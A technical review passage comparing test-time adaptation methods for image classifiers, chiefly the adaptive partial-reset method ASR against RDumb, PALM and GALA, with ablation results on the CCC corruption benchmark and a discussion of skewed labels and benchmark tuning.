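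ASR's advantage over RDumb was smaller with a ViT. On CCC-Hard, ROID scored 14.3% on its own, 25.7% with RDumb and 28.1% with ASR. Another method, REM, beat the combination of ROID and ASR by more than 4 points on the two easier levels but fell to 11.0% on CCC-Hard, below the frozen ViT's 14.8%.

With a much smaller transformer, ViT-Tiny, ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.10%, chance level for 1,000 classes, with or without either kind of reset. Lim and colleagues blame the network's limited capacity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ETA with ASR reached 5.3% with the same network.

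Resets make little difference when models don't collapse. ROID averaged 46.2% on its own and 46.5% with ASR on four visual styles, including paintings and sketches, repeated 20 times. ASR increased ROID's running time by 60%, from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds per batch.

### Timing, share or penalty?

Lim and colleagues changed one part of ASR at a time, using ROID on a single run from each CCC level. The last column shows accuracy averaged over the three levels.

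| Version | CCC-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ROID without resets | 11.81% | 33.91% |
| Resets at fixed intervals | 17.16% | 35.86% |
| Triggered resets, last 20% of layers | 16.83% | 35.37% |
| Triggered resets, last 50% | 20.80% | 37.93% |
| Triggered resets, last 80% | 19.68% | 37.27% |
| Triggered resets, all layers | 15.99% | 35.39% |
| Full ASR | 21.36% | 38.32% |

Restoring half the layers instead of all of them raised the average by 2.5 points. The average rose only 0.4 points more when the share of layers restored varied with the excess. With one run per level, that extra gain could easily be chance, so always restoring half would be a reasonable simplification.

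The benefit of the trigger is harder to judge. ASR beat the best of four fixed-interval versions, which averaged 35.86%, by 2.5 points. But the fixed-interval version that reset every 1,000 steps averaged only 7.7%, while ROID with RDumb, which uses the same interval, averaged about 34.5% on these runs. Lim and colleagues don't explain this failure. The fixed-interval version kept the penalty for moving away from earlier weights, and its stored averages change at every reset, so the penalty and the resets may have interfered with each other. A timer that always resets half the layers, without the penalty, would be a fairer comparison.

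Without ASR's other components, ROID averaged 34.46% with RDumb's reset timer and 31.69% with SAR's rule, which resets only when entropy is very low. It averaged 37.26% with ASR's rule, so ASR's reset timing and choice of layers together account for about three-quarters of the full method's gain over plain ROID.

The case for flexible timing is stronger when the stream is irregular. In a version of CCC-Hard where each corruption lasted a random time, RDumb lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

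### Skewed labels and unnecessary resets

Predictions can concentrate on a few classes because the model is collapsing or because the images come from only a few classes. Lim and colleagues argue that ASR can handle the second case because the moving average rises along with the skew. But the average can't rise in their algorithm, because any value above it triggers a reset that returns the average to −6.21.

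Suppose a ResNet-50 receives a batch that contains only one breed of dog, classifies every image correctly, and gives that breed a logit 10 higher than each of the other 999 classes. K_t is then about −0.48, far above the average, so ASR restores every layer. If the next batch contains the same breed, ASR restores them again. On a stream sorted by class, the model might never keep an update for long.

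Milder skew did little harm. When neighboring images tended to share a class, ROID with ASR scored 49.1% on a long ImageNet-C stream, compared with 49.5% when the images were shuffled. It stayed about a point ahead of plain ROID in both cases.

This may be because some unnecessary resets are harmless or even useful. Lim and colleagues checked each reset on a batch with evenly distributed labels, where only a problem with the model could cause concentrated predictions. Accuracy improved when they allowed more resets that failed this check. They conclude that a batch with skewed predictions produces biased updates, so interrupting adaptation is worthwhile even if the model is still working well. The test used one run with ROID and doesn't show how many unnecessary resets would be too many.

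Partial resets also do little harm to accuracy. When a reset lowered accuracy, the average drop was 2.5 points for ASR and 11.6 points for RDumb, and the model recovered in 32 batches with ASR and 214 with RDumb. The batch count stops at the next reset, so ASR's recovery time may be low partly because its resets can come closer together.

Hwang and colleagues avoid skewed labels by testing the model on a stored set with one image per class. A long series of dog images changes at most one image in that set, as long as the model labels them correctly. In 100 runs on foggy images received one at a time, their method never collapsed, while some recent methods collapsed in up to two-thirds of the runs. ASR isn't suitable for such small batches. With four images per batch on CCC-Easy, ROID with ASR scored 25.6%, below the frozen model's 33.9%.

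### Tuning on the benchmark

ASR's settings came from 5% of one CCC-Hard run, which is a small part of the benchmark but still about 375,000 labeled images. RDumb's reset interval came from corruptions outside CCC, which puts RDumb at a disadvantage in this comparison.

ASR shows little sign of overfitting to the run used for tuning. On that run, it beat RDumb by 6.9 points with ROID, close to its 6.8-point average over all nine runs. The settings also worked on the other datasets without changes, but they didn't carry over between networks. For the ViT, λ is 0.1 instead of 20, so ASR almost always resets close to half the layers. The moving average also starts at 0.69, higher than any value K_t can reach, which delays the first reset.

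### Choosing layers on long streams

PALM and auto-weighting, the two methods in the first table that choose or weight layers, had the lowest accuracy in that table at every level of CCC. Both were far less accurate than the frozen model, even on CCC-Easy.

In earlier tests on an ImageNet-C stream of 75,000 images, PALM and auto-weighting both had accuracies of about 40%, compared with 18% for the frozen model. On the version with 750,000 images, Lim and colleagues measured 12.7% for PALM and 13.5% for auto-weighting. Maharana and colleagues describe PALM as balancing the ability to learn with stability, but it achieved neither on the longer stream. The order of the corruptions and perhaps some settings differed between the tests, but the decline suggests that choosing layers by these scores doesn't stop errors from building up.

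These failures don't show how GALA would perform, because it checks the direction of each update and changes only one layer at a time. The comparison by Lim and colleagues doesn't include GALA, and a search found no study that runs it on CCC or combines it with weight resets. The closest match was PACE, by Sójka and colleagues, which stops and restarts adaptation for the whole model.

The two approaches could complement each other. GALA's score stays high when updates consistently push the model toward the wrong class, as they might have in the fog example, where a model came to label almost every image "geyser". Prediction concentration would rise in that case and could trigger a reset. GALA might in turn slow the damage between resets, so the model would need fewer of them.

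A combined method would also have to move GALA's anchor whenever it reset a layer. Suppose the anchor lies 5 units from the source weights in a useful direction, and a reset returns the layer to the source without moving the anchor. The layer's displacement from the anchor would then be 5 units in the opposite direction. Each 1-unit step to relearn the useful change would score −1, and GALA would block the layer from relearning it until the anchor next moved.
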